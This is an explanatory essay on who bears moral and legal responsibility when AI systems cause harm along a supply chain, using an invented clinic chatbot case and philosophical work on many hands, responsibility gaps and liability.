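# Moral and legal responsibility for harm along the AI supply chain

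## Who is in an AI supply chain, and what it means to be responsible

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations and people whose data, models, software, services and decisions together produce an AI system's effects. Few organisations make such a system alone. For example, one company may train a general model, another adapt it to a particular trade, and a third deploy it, while a human operator monitors it. When the system harms someone, each of them can blame the others.

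Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about who should answer for harm caused by an AI system. Some look first to the person operating the system, some to the organisation that chose to use it, and some to the developer of the model. Others would hold each supplier responsible for its own part of the work, make all of them liable together, or cover the loss through contracts, insurance or a common fund. The choice depends partly on facts about the chain, such as who knew of a danger and who could have removed it. It also depends on what "responsible" means, because in practice someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

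### The links of the chain

The first party in the chain is the data supplier, which collects, labels, licenses or publishes data for training or adapting a model. It knows where its data came from and how carefully its workers labelled it, and it can correct the labels, but it seldom knows what the finished model will be used for. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI companies contracting out data cleaning and labelling across borders, where differences in labour and privacy law lower both the cost and the legal risk. A large supplier may serve several rival companies. Scale AI, for example, has prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to public documents collected in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026).

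The developer trains the underlying model. It also runs the tests, so it knows the most about the model's weaknesses, and it can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model. Developers mostly sell access rather than copies. The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers through an API (a connection between programs) and gets an output back, so the model stays under the developer's control after the sale. Cobbe and colleagues found that such companies typically reserve the right to change or cancel the service at will, and make few, if any, checks on who their customers are and what they intend.

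An integrator often sits between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. This is a firm that adapts the model or builds it into a product for others, and a single chain may contain several. One integrator repackaged Amazon's facial recognition as exam-proctoring software for universities. An integrator writes the model's standing instructions, sets its thresholds, and adds or removes safeguards, usually without access to the model itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs.

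The deployer, such as a bank or hospital, uses the finished system in its own activity. It knows its customers, staff and workload, and it decides whether to use the system and how many people will watch it. One of those people is the operator, who runs or supervises the system. Operators see each case as it arises and can step in if they have time. The end user gives the system requests or relies on its output, and knows things about their own situation that nobody upstream can know. The injured person is sometimes the end user and sometimes someone who never used the system, such as a pedestrian.

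The terms for these roles vary. In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" is the developer and the "deployer" is the organisation using the system. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the integrator, the firm between the developer and that organisation.

Even a simple AI supply chain, with no general-purpose language model in it, can involve many parties. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes an example from a hospital. A company builds a tool that examines lung X-rays for signs of cancer. It buys a voice recognition model from a second company so that doctors can dictate comments into the report. Patient data flows both ways between the hospital and the tool's developer. Three British regulators have an interest: those for medical devices, data protection and quality of care.

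### Why no one sees the whole

Cobbe and colleagues argue that these actors are connected by the flow of data between systems that different organisations control. They give the example of a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers belonging to others. The thermostat depends on all of these parties, even if they never agreed to work together or don't know that the others exist.

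Each actor can generally identify whoever it deals with directly, and perhaps whoever is one step further along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which it cannot identify others the "accountability horizon". Even within that horizon, the developer knows how the model fails and the deployer knows where it is used, but each lacks the other's knowledge. Reed and colleagues list three reasons why firms do not pass warnings down the chain: they keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks come from the way two components interact, so nobody could have found them by examining either component alone.

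The participants in the chain can also differ from one request to another, because one service's output may determine which service the data goes to next. Who took part may become clear only afterwards. Faults still pass along the chain. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every product that relies on it has the same weakness, and the firms selling those products may learn of it only when something odd happens. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that typically no one actor is in overall control, but not that everyone is equally responsible. Some firms supply only background services that make no real difference to the outcome, while others largely determine it.

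Cen and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, have measured part of this structure. They began with 36 large model companies and searched month by month for news and company announcements from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or partners with whom from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the network contains 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. It has loops, and a company can be upstream in one deal and downstream in another. ByteDance, for instance, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Among the 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth hold about 80% of all ties and about 85% of ties concerning models. 852 actors lie within two steps downstream of OpenAI, counting only the supply of goods and services. A developer in that position could not follow what all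 of them do with its model, even without the accountability horizon.

The numbers are counts of reported ties, not revenue, and about 80% of the links rest on a single document. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, could not check four, and found one with the wrong status. A more serious limit is that the map is poor evidence about the bottom of the supply chain, though it is good evidence of concentration at the top. The researchers started from model companies, searched in English, and dropped any actor that appeared fewer than three times, so small clinics and the small firms that sell them chatbots will mostly be missing.

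### The clinic example

An invented case lets us compare rules on the same facts. A clinic offers its patients a triage chatbot, a program that asks about symptoms and advises how urgently they need care. A patient describes symptoms, and the chatbot advises waiting. The patient has a stroke and loses $1,000,000. The chatbot came to give that advice in the following way.

| Link | Its part in the harm |
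|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sold mislabelled dialogues for training |
| Developer | Had test results showing that the model understates urgent symptoms |
| Integrator | Removed the flag that sends doubtful cases to a nurse |
| Deployer (the clinic) | Had one nurse watching forty chats |
| Operator (the nurse) | Was watching all forty and did not catch the error |
| End user and injured person (the patient) | Left out one symptom |

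Catching the error required both the flag and adequate staffing. Without the flag, nothing would have drawn a nurse to this chat, and a nurse covering forty chats alone would not have read the alert.

### The problem of many hands

The clinic example is a case of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it becomes difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he explained that blaming only the group makes its members all equally guilty or all excused, regardless of what each of them did.

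The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount that she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were that developers could dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people could blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and software companies could own software without being liable for it. The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists two software errors, a failed microswitch, and fewer safety features than earlier versions had. Several groups of people contributed to those faults, and each could regard its own part as too small to matter.

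Supply chains make this worse because nobody has authority over the whole chain. Thompson's remedy for large organisations is to put named people in charge of monitoring how the organisation works and correcting its defects, so that it is clear who failed when things go wrong. This requires someone with the authority to appoint them. A government department has such a person, and so did the manufacturer of the Therac-25. The data supplier, developer, integrator and clinic are linked only by contracts between neighbours in the chain, often on terms that the larger party wrote. There is a separate dispute about whether the result can be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible though nobody meets the usual conditions.

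### Senses of responsibility

Much of the argument about AI harms mixes up different claims about responsibility. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates four senses of "A is responsible for O", adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means that A was a cause of O, though not necessarily the only or main one. In the clinic example every party plausibly qualifies, including the patient, whose omission of a symptom may have changed the advice. Calling someone a cause in this sense does not judge their conduct, but people still hear a judgment. Porter and colleagues note that NHS England advises its incident investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame.

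Role responsibility is forward-looking and covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position, such as the nurse's duty to monitor the chats. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A driver who must take over an automated car in an instant has a role that is not achievable. Monitoring forty chats is very likely not achievable for a nurse either, so the clinic has to justify assigning that task.

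Moral responsibility has two stages. An outcome is attributable to A if A helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. A is then accountable, and deserves blame, if A also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. The developer would struggle to deny foresight, since its own tests had exposed the fault. The integrator might plead that it never saw those tests. Thompson would accept ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and he would not require foresight of the exact mistake. It is enough that the integrator should have known such errors were probable, as the flag for doubtful cases suggests.

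Legal liability means that the law can punish a party or order it to pay compensation. Liability normally requires a causal link and a legal duty, but these alone are not enough. A party may be liable without deserving much blame, and may also escape liability for conduct that deserves blame.

The duty to answer and repair deserves separate mention, although Porter and colleagues do not give it its own category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* remarks that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that a concern with who must pay obscures other useful parts of the idea. Nissenbaum was interested in answerability. For Cobbe and colleagues, accountability is an arrangement in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can impose consequences. The developer might pay the patient nothing and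 still be the only party able to explain why the model understates urgent symptoms and to correct the problem. Brown therefore wants channels for reporting faults back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them.

The chatbot is not among the candidates. Porter and colleagues take the prevailing view that an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so it can have tasks but not duties or liability. Saying that the chatbot was at fault explains what went wrong, but we still have to ask which people or organisations should answer for it.

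### Forms of legal liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a kind the duty covers. The patient would have to make this case separately against each defendant. Under vicarious liability, an employer is also liable for its employees' negligence, so the clinic would be liable for a nurse's carelessness even if the clinic itself had taken reasonable care.

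Strict liability does not require proof of fault. If it applied to the developer, the patient would not need to show that the tests were inadequate or that releasing the model was careless, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. The patient would still have to show that the developer's product or activity caused the harm.

Product liability falls on those who make or supply a defective product, for the harm the defect causes. It is usually strict, though a defective product can also support a claim in negligence. Which defect a claim relies on matters in practice. Porter and colleagues imagine a crewless ship that collides with another vessel because salt has clouded its cameras and its AI system then fails to classify the obstacle. They expect the victims' lawyers to prefer a claim about the cameras, because tracing the AI system's failure to a particular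 person or company would be far harder.

Joint and several liability means that a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. If the clinic and the integrator are both liable on these terms, the patient can collect the full $1,000,000 from the clinic alone. The clinic can then recover the integrator's share through a claim for contribution, but if the integrator is bankrupt, the clinic bears that share too. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, of Cobbe and colleagues' paper counts joint and several liability and product liability among the existing models that remain useful for AI.

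### Two faults, each enough to defeat the safeguard

Suppose the patient sues the integrator and the clinic in negligence. Under the ordinary test of causation, the patient must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's fault. The integrator replies that, with one nurse for forty chats, nobody would have read the flag in time. The clinic replies that, without the flag, even a fully staffed desk would have had no reason to open this chat. Both are right on the facts, and if a court accepts both replies, neither will be held liable, even though both were careless.

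Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He objects that anyone who uses it relies on somebody else being responsible, yet if the excuse is valid for one party, it is valid for all of them. He therefore amends the test so that an action counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce it. Both the missing flag and the short staffing count as causes under this test, because the flag would have made the difference if the clinic had had enough nurses, and the staffing would have if the flag had been there.

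Porter and colleagues reach the same result with the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The model's bad advice and the missing flag are together enough for the error to go uncorrected, however the clinic is staffed, and they would not be enough without the flag's removal. The bad advice and the thin staffing form another such set. The clinic's one remaining reply is that no flagged case ever arrived for the nurse to miss, so its staffing played no part. That argument is harder to dismiss than the first. Even if it fails, the two tests establish only that both firms were causes, not how much of the $1,000,000 each should pay.

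## Whether anyone is morally responsible when many people contribute

The developer, the integrator and the clinic may all have helped cause the patient's loss, but each deserves blame only if it could have acted differently and could have foreseen what might follow. Some philosophers argue that when an AI system is involved in a serious harm, there may be nobody who meets both conditions, and so nobody to blame. Others think we can always find someone to blame if we look properly, though the two sides often have different cases in mind.

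### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts with how we assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and can therefore control it. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither the operator's case nor the manufacturer's.

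One of his examples is an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in a building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. Nothing is broken, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. But the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this one. The general argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
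2. Learning systems act on patterns that nobody wrote down and nobody can fully inspect, and some systems go on changing while in use.
3. Their makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control some of what they do.
4. The systems themselves cannot be responsible.
5. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defends the fourth step using the example of an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Its programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but not if they had warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it had learned to make choices they could not predict or control. The commander accepted a risk by sending it out, much as an officer does by firing long-range artillery that may miss its target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but fails for a weapon that really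 chooses its own targets. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders don't control their decisions but who are too young to be responsible for them. Since he holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator company might still be responsible for selling elevators of this type without properly advertising their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it matters a great deal for supply chains and is the main point in the clinic example. The patient can complain that the developer sold a model it knew to understate urgent symptoms, whether or not the developer could have predicted this particular answer.

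He also denies that statistics help, since even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors. That is true, but it counts against responsibility only if being responsible requires foreseeing the particular error. Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, requires only that errors of that kind were probable.

### Unforeseeable harms and small faults

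The unpredictability of AI systems and the problem of many hands are separate problems, though people often confuse them. A harm can be unforeseeable when only one person was involved, and many people can each contribute to a harm that all of them could have foreseen. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a study of AI systems that might organise crimes, first explains the responsibility gap by saying that nobody can predict what the system will do. Krook then offers the problem of many hands as another way of thinking about the same gap.

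We can separate the two by changing the clinic example. Suppose that the data supplier labelled its dialogues correctly, the developer's tests found nothing wrong, the integrator kept the flag, and the clinic had plenty of nurses. A patient describes a stroke in words that nobody had thought to test. The chatbot advises waiting, and no flag appears because the program rates its answer as certain. Nobody was careless in this version, so Matthias's argument has some force. In the original version, the supplier, developer, integrator and clinic all did something wrong, but no single fault may look serious enough to match a loss of $1,000,000.

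Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and corporations were producing harms with many contributors and no clear culprit long before machine learning. They give the example of a partly automated car. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, a third provides the machine learning, and the data comes from other people's driving. A standards body, a traffic authority and a licensing agency are also involved. Responsibility is already hard to trace in such an arrangement, and the opacity of AI makes it harder.

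A trained model can hide the people involved in making it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that such a model combines many people's judgments into one object. Some of them wrote the training data, others ranked the model's outputs, and others set the thresholds for testing it. A systematic flaw in any of these sources reaches every deployment of the model at once, unless something downstream catches it. When the model fails, people talk as if it had acted alone. Singhal argues that only people and institutions can answer for the result, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

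That is a sensible way to assign responsibility in the original version. The developer knew about the weakness and could fix it. The integrator had authority over the flag, and the clinic had authority over staffing. It helps less with the clean version, where nobody had the knowledge.

### What exactly is missing

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish but often find no one who deserves it. He cites psychological experiments that suggest people want punishment to fit what the wrongdoer deserves, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. He thinks the robots will not deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either, because this kind of punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and ordinary carelessness is not enough.

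Danaher thinks large teams make this worse. If hundreds of engineers contribute to a robot and none of them controls the final product, each deserves at most a little blame, and their combined blame may fall far short of the gravity of the harm. One reply is that the company deserves the blame. Danaher doubts that this would satisfy people, and mentions the public anger after the 2008 financial crisis, when many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but they think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its individual members. On this view, even after blaming the company, we would still have to ask who in the company did what.

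Danaher admits that the gap he describes need not trouble a strict believer in deserved punishment, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. The trouble is that people still want someone punished, which may lead them to punish a scapegoat. In the clinic example, the obvious scapegoat is the nurse.

His argument is weaker for the original version of the clinic example. A developer that has seen its model understate urgent symptoms and sells it for medical use without telling anyone may well be reckless. Whether particular employees were reckless depends on who saw the results and who decided to sell the model anyway.

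Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and having no one to blame is only one of them. The table applies all four to the clinic.

| Gap | What is missing | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | No one's fault seems as serious as the loss |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | The nurse cannot tell the patient why the chatbot advised waiting |
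| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | If the clinic were public, its managers might have to refer questions to a private supplier |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The integrator removes the flag without considering which patients depend on it |

One of these gaps can exist without the others. The developer might be plainly to blame but unable to explain why the model gave this answer, or its engineers might explain everything very well even though nobody deserves blame. A lack of active responsibility differs from the other gaps because it exists before anyone gets hurt, when someone can still correct it.

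### The case against a gap

The strongest argument against a responsibility gap is that we already judge people for taking risks, even when they could not predict exactly what would go wrong. A company that releases an unpredictable system can therefore be judged for choosing to release it. The usual questions apply: whether the company took reasonable care (negligence), whether its staff did the jobs they had accepted (role duties), and whether it can justify its decision to the people it affected (answerability).

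*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) develops this case with an account of control. On this account, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order the commander can give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the order were given, and in none of them if it were not. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not control whether it bombs these particular soldiers, since in some similar situations it would not attack. But the commander does control whether there is a risk of such a bombing, because the risk exists if and only if the weapon is sent out.

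The same is true of the clinic. Its managers could not control what the chatbot told this patient, but they decided whether patients would face the risk of bad advice from a chatbot. Himmelreich restricts the point to people who have a real choice about deployment. A nurse who arrives at work to find the system already running does not have that choice.

Although Matthias said that responsibility requires both control and knowledge, Himmelreich deals only with control. Someone who unknowingly carries an infection into a crowded room controls, in Himmelreich's sense, whether the people there face a risk, but we would still hesitate to blame that person. So Himmelreich's argument works well when the clinic knew, or should have known, that chatbots sometimes miss emergencies, which any clinic should know by now, but less well for a danger that nobody had any reason to suspect.

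He also offers a definition under which gaps are rarer than they first appear. A gap exists when a system that can act but cannot be morally responsible does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been. In the clean version of the case, if a careful nurse reading the same message would also have advised waiting, nobody would blame the nurse, so when a chatbot gives that advice, the harm is an accident and there is no gap. A gap exists only if a person would have been blameworthy for giving the chatbot's answer and nobody in the chain could reasonably have prevented it. Such cases are possible, because models sometimes fail at things that people find easy, but they are a small part of what Matthias had in mind.

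Himmelreich himself isn't sure that gaps are always a problem, since his definition also covers harm done by animals. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several forms, so that people can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Königs (2022) thinks believers in the gap must say more clearly when gaps arise and why we should worry about them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that we should sometimes welcome them.

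The critics are right about the original version of the clinic example, in which several people were at fault in ordinary ways. In the clean version, they can show that someone took a risk and owes the patient an explanation. Whether that person also deserves blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking. If the chatbot helps many patients who would otherwise wait days to see anyone, and everyone took proper care, then perhaps nobody deserves blame, and it would be a mistake to look for someone to blame.

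### Hilbert's layers of intention

A recent attempt to show that responsibility never runs out comes from Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the journal PNAS in October. Every machine learning system, he argues, begins with a goal that some human chose. He divides what follows into layers:

- **Layer 0:** someone chooses the objective, meaning what the system optimises for.
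- **Layer 1:** the developer selects data and trains the model.
- **Layer 2:** a company decides where to use the system, with which instructions and safeguards, and for whom.
- **Layer 3:** a user types a request.
- **Layer 4:** users and operators watch for harm and correct it.

Perhaps nobody intended the harmful output, but people made deliberate choices at every layer. Hilbert grades their responsibility by how specifically their intentions concerned that output, and by what they knew or should have known.

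Hilbert explains the grading with dice. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows what it will show, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result. If damage occurs whenever the same number comes up five times in a row, the maker can calculate how likely that is and print a warning, and much of the responsibility then shifts to whoever keeps rolling. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer didn't choose the words that a user received, but it did choose the process that set the odds.

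The analogy explains why randomness is no excuse, since a person who builds a lottery in which some tickets injure people cannot blame the draw. It breaks down because we can calculate the odds for a die, knowing how many sides it has and that they are equally likely, but we cannot do this for a language model. Hilbert puts the chance of five equal rolls in a row at 0.01%, which is roughly right for five rolls of one chosen number (one in 7,776). For five rolls of any one number, the case he describes, the chance is one in 1,296, or about 0.08%. The error does not affect his argument, and anyone can correct it. For language models, Hilbert writes in the same article that no one can certify how a model will behave across all possible inputs, and that the number of possible inputs for one full-length prompt to GPT-4, an old model, was about 1 followed by 640,000 zeros.

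So the developer, unlike the dice maker, can't print the odds. It can test for the kinds of failure it has reason to expect and tell customers what it found. The odds also change after release, when an integrator rewrites the model's standing instructions or a user phrases a question differently. None of this excuses the developer in the clinic example, because it had run the tests and knew the results.

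Hilbert replies to worries about prediction by considering categories of output instead of particular outputs. Liability requires only that people's decisions made the category a foreseeable risk. Who could foresee the harm then depends on how wide the category is. Everyone, including the patient, could foresee that the chatbot would sometimes be wrong. The developer, and probably the integrator, could foresee that it would tell people with urgent symptoms to wait. Nobody could foresee that it would misread this particular sentence. If the category is wide enough, every harm counts as foreseeable, and the grading no longer separates careful people from careless ones.

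His boldest claim is that "for all practical purposes, the chain is never broken", although it can get weaker. He allows one exception, a system that could replace its goals with ones that did not derive from any human input, but he says that no such system exists. If a second model generates the training signal for the first, the chain gets longer but still leads back to people. There is a separate dispute about whether AI agents that exceed their instructions are a problem for this claim.

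People make AI systems on purpose, so deliberate choices always lie somewhere behind the output. But deliberate choices lie behind nearly everything, and they don't always make the people who made them responsible for what follows. Parents decide to have a child and make thousands of choices about its upbringing, but we don't blame them for a burglary the child commits at forty. Sparrow uses this comparison to argue that programmers stop being responsible for a machine once it is autonomous. Hilbert also uses parents, but his are lending the car to a fifteen-year-old. The comparisons differ in whether the child is still in the parents' care. A developer that runs its model on its own servers, watches how it behaves and can change it tomorrow looks more like the parent of the fifteen-year-old. A developer that has published a copy for anyone to download has less control over what happens next.

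Hilbert and Matthias can therefore both be right about the clean version. There is an unbroken chain of human choices, and each person in it may deserve almost no blame. Hilbert's grading is more useful for the original version, though what people knew matters more than which layer they belong to. The integrator and the clinic both belong mainly to Layer 2, so the layers alone don't separate them. Hilbert would also borrow from the law on cleaning up pollution to settle each party's share.

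### Responsibility without fault

Several philosophers take a middle position on the responsibility gap. They accept that nobody may be at fault for a harm but argue that someone can still be responsible for it, though they differ on what "responsible" means.

Luciano Floridi argued in 2016 that a network of people and programs can produce a harmful result out of steps that are each harmless. He would hold everyone whose step mattered fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. This resembles strict liability in law, and part of its appeal is that it gives everyone in the network a reason to watch what the others are doing. In the clean version, the developer, the integrator and the clinic would all be responsible. The approach is less helpful in the original version, because the developer that ignored its own tests and the patient who forgot a symptom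 would both be presumed fully responsible, and the hard question of whom to excuse would remain.

Trystan Goetze (2022) answers with the idea of moral entanglement. When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents apologise and offer to fix it, even if they were watching as carefully as anyone could. It would be odd for them to say that it had nothing to do with them. Goetze thinks computing professionals stand in a similar relation to the systems they design. This explains why an engineer who built the chatbot should react to the patient's stroke differently from a stranger who reads about it. The idea applies most naturally to designers, and less clearly to a data supplier that sold some dialogues and never learned what they were for.

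Maximilian Kiener, also in 2022, asked whether a person can take responsibility by choice. Patients make it permissible for a surgeon to cut them open by consenting to it. Perhaps people can likewise acquire a new duty by declaring that they will answer for a system. Kiener means answerability, so a clinic manager who took responsibility would owe the patient an explanation and a serious response, without becoming guilty of anything. People can take responsibility before or after the harm. The weakness is that this depends on someone volunteering, which a firm's lawyers will usually advise against.

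All three proposals are mainly about harm without fault. Floridi's also covers harm with many contributors, but not how to treat contributors who are at fault to different degrees.

### Testing the clinic and the integrator

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the NESS test to identify who contributed to a harm. Under this test, a person contributed if their action was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. They hold a contributor morally responsible only if the contributor also had an opportunity to avoid contributing.

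Under the NESS test, the integrator and the clinic cannot avoid responsibility by blaming each other. The clinic's only remaining defense was that the shortage could not have contributed to the harm, because no flagged case ever reached the nurse.

An old puzzle in the philosophy of law seems to support the clinic. One enemy poisons the water in a desert traveller's flask, and another, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the flask. The traveller dies of thirst. The poison was enough to kill the traveller, but it didn't, because the second enemy emptied the flask first. The clinic would like to argue that its staffing, like the poison, was enough to cause the harm but did not cause it.

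The clinic case is more like a torch that has neither a bulb nor a battery. If someone falls in the dark, whoever took the battery can say that it would have made no difference without a bulb, but we would not conclude that only the missing bulb left the person in the dark. In the desert case, one chain of events took effect before another could. Nothing like that happened with the torch, which needed two parts to give light and had neither. The clinic's safeguard also needed two parts, an alert and somebody free to read it, so it seems fairer to count both firms as contributors.

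Each of them could also have avoided contributing. The integrator could have left the flag in place, and because the flag existed to catch doubtful cases, the integrator had good reason to expect what followed. The clinic could have hired more nurses or accepted fewer chats. Neither could have saved the patient alone, but the test is whether each could have avoided its own contribution.

Reading forty chats at once was very likely impossible, so the nurse, unlike the two firms, had no real opportunity to do better. The patient may have contributed by leaving out a symptom, but probably had no way of knowing that it mattered. If we judged responsibility only by who helped cause the harm, we would treat the nurse and the patient like the two firms.

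The test identifies who contributed and who could have avoided it, but not how much blame each deserves. It can't determine, for example, whether the integrator deserves twice as much blame as the clinic or half as much. It is also of little use in the clean version, where it can identify the causes but no one was at fault.

Even a reader who finds the desert case a closer analogy than the torch case should assign the clinic some blame. It ran a service in which nobody could have acted on a warning, and this put every patient who used it at risk. The clinic controlled that risk, in Himmelreich's sense, and deserves blame for imposing it whether or not the shortage of nurses helped cause this patient's loss.

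### Why compensation does not settle blame

The clinic could then deserve blame but owe this patient nothing, because a claim for compensation normally requires that the defendant caused the loss. Conversely, in the clean version, strict liability might make the developer pay the whole $1,000,000 even though it did nothing wrong.

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article, which makes the responsibility gap look more alarming than it is. The premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control is plausible for blame but false for strict liability, which exists to make people pay without proof of fault. Danaher accepts that strict liability, vicarious liability or a social insurance fund could cover compensation, so he concentrates on punishment. Some schemes pay without even establishing the cause of the harm. Hilbert reports that about 60% of the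 awards from the American fund for vaccine injuries are settlements, paid without any official conclusion that a vaccine was the cause.

A payment can also end the inquiry too early. If the developer's insurer settles with the patient, the patient can pay the bills but may never learn who saw the test results or why the company sold the model anyway. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will be enough without a change in how people explain and take responsibility for what they do. The employees who ignored the results might carry on as before, and the next clinic would get the same model.

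Danaher considers a rule that would try to settle blame in advance. Companies that make autonomous robots would accept something like military command responsibility, so senior managers would answer for whatever the robots did. Managers would know this before entering the business, which makes the rule fairer, and they would have a strong reason to be careful. But a manager might be blamed for a harm nobody could have foreseen, and that may seem unjust to people who think punishment should match what a person did.

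## The view that the human operator or user should answer

Danaher's rule would make senior managers answer for whatever their company's robots did. A more common view is that the person using or supervising the system when the harm happened should answer for it. Companies often argue this in their own defense after an accident, and courts hold lawyers responsible for filing citations that a chatbot invented.

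### The case for the rule

Someone who turns on a driver-assistance system, or pastes a chatbot's answer into a letter, has chosen to rely on it. The supplier has usually warned them that the system makes mistakes. They are also there when something goes wrong and may be able to stop the harm, whereas the engineers who trained the model probably don't know that anything is happening. Users would also have less reason to check the result if they expected somebody else to answer for it.

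Some accidents fit this argument well. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Doing so overrode Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

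Lawyers who file invented citations are an even clearer case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fake. He had asked ChatGPT to improve his writing and had not read the result before filing it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring anyone, so she reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added the false citations, and the other two had let the filings go out under their names without checking them. She did not sanction their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

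The rules on court filings bind the lawyers who sign them, so these rulings don't decide whether a developer might owe something to a client who lost a case. But the rulings seem fair to the lawyers, because anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, and a lawyer can delete the citation if it doesn't.

### Elish's objection

Operators often have much less control than this view assumes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame a human who could do little about it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

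Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, causing a stall. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

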